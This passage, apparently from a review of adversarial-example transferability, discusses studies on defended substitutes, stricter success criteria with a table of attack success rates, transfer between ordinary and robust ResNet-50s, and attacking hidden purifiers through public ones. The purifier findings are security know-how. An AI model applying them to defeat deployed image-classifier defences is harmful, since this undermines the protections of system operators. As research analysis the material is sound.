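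Fenaux and colleagues also report that a defended substitute's robustness does not predict how well its adversarial examples transfer. This finding compares only defended models, so it does not contradict the claim that defended models make better substitutes than ordinary ones. The evidence is weak because they tested only ten CIFAR-10 substitutes. Correlations for individual attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and with so few models even 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

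### Stricter tests

Wang and colleagues argue that common tests exaggerate transfer. These tests usually allow changes of 16 levels and count any wrong answer as a success, so a perturbation can succeed by degrading the image instead of exploiting a weakness the models share. To reduce this problem, they used smaller perturbations, required a particular wrong answer, or did both. They also used only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

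The table shows the attacks' average success against three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute. BFA, MEF and OPS were each the best attack of its kind in the earlier benchmark review.

| Attack | Any wrong answer, 16 levels | Any wrong answer, 4 levels | Chosen wrong answer, 16 levels | Chosen wrong answer, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
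| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

With changes limited to 4 levels and any wrong answer allowed, all four attacks still fooled the substitute at least 96% of the time, so they had not stopped working. But the drop does not prove that the higher rates came from damage to the image, because a smaller limit also weakens perturbations that exploit a weakness the two models share, especially if the target's class boundary is slightly further away than the substitute's. Testing random noise of the same size on the same models would help separate the two effects.

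Sharing an architecture did not guarantee transfer either. With changes of 4 levels, attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 at most 2.2% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Both models were ImageNet classifiers, so an attacker with the right dataset and architecture could still fail because the developer had trained the target differently.

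However, public defences can help attackers overcome private ones. Wang and colleagues showed this with purifiers, programs that try to remove perturbations from an image before a classifier sees it. They tested eight purifiers with the same ResNet-50 classifier and changes of up to 4 levels. PGD on the classifier alone succeeded 16.5% of the time on average. When they also ran the attack through a different, public purifier, the success rate averaged 79.5% and was at least 58.0% against every purifier.

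The attacker in this test had the classifier's exact weights, and the only thing the attacker did not know was which purifier the defender used. The choice of public purifier as a stand-in also mattered, since attacks made with a simple blurring filter succeeded less than 14% of the time against four of the five most complex purifiers. Hiding the choice of purifier therefore offers little protection if the classifier is public and the attacker has a good stand-in for the purifier.
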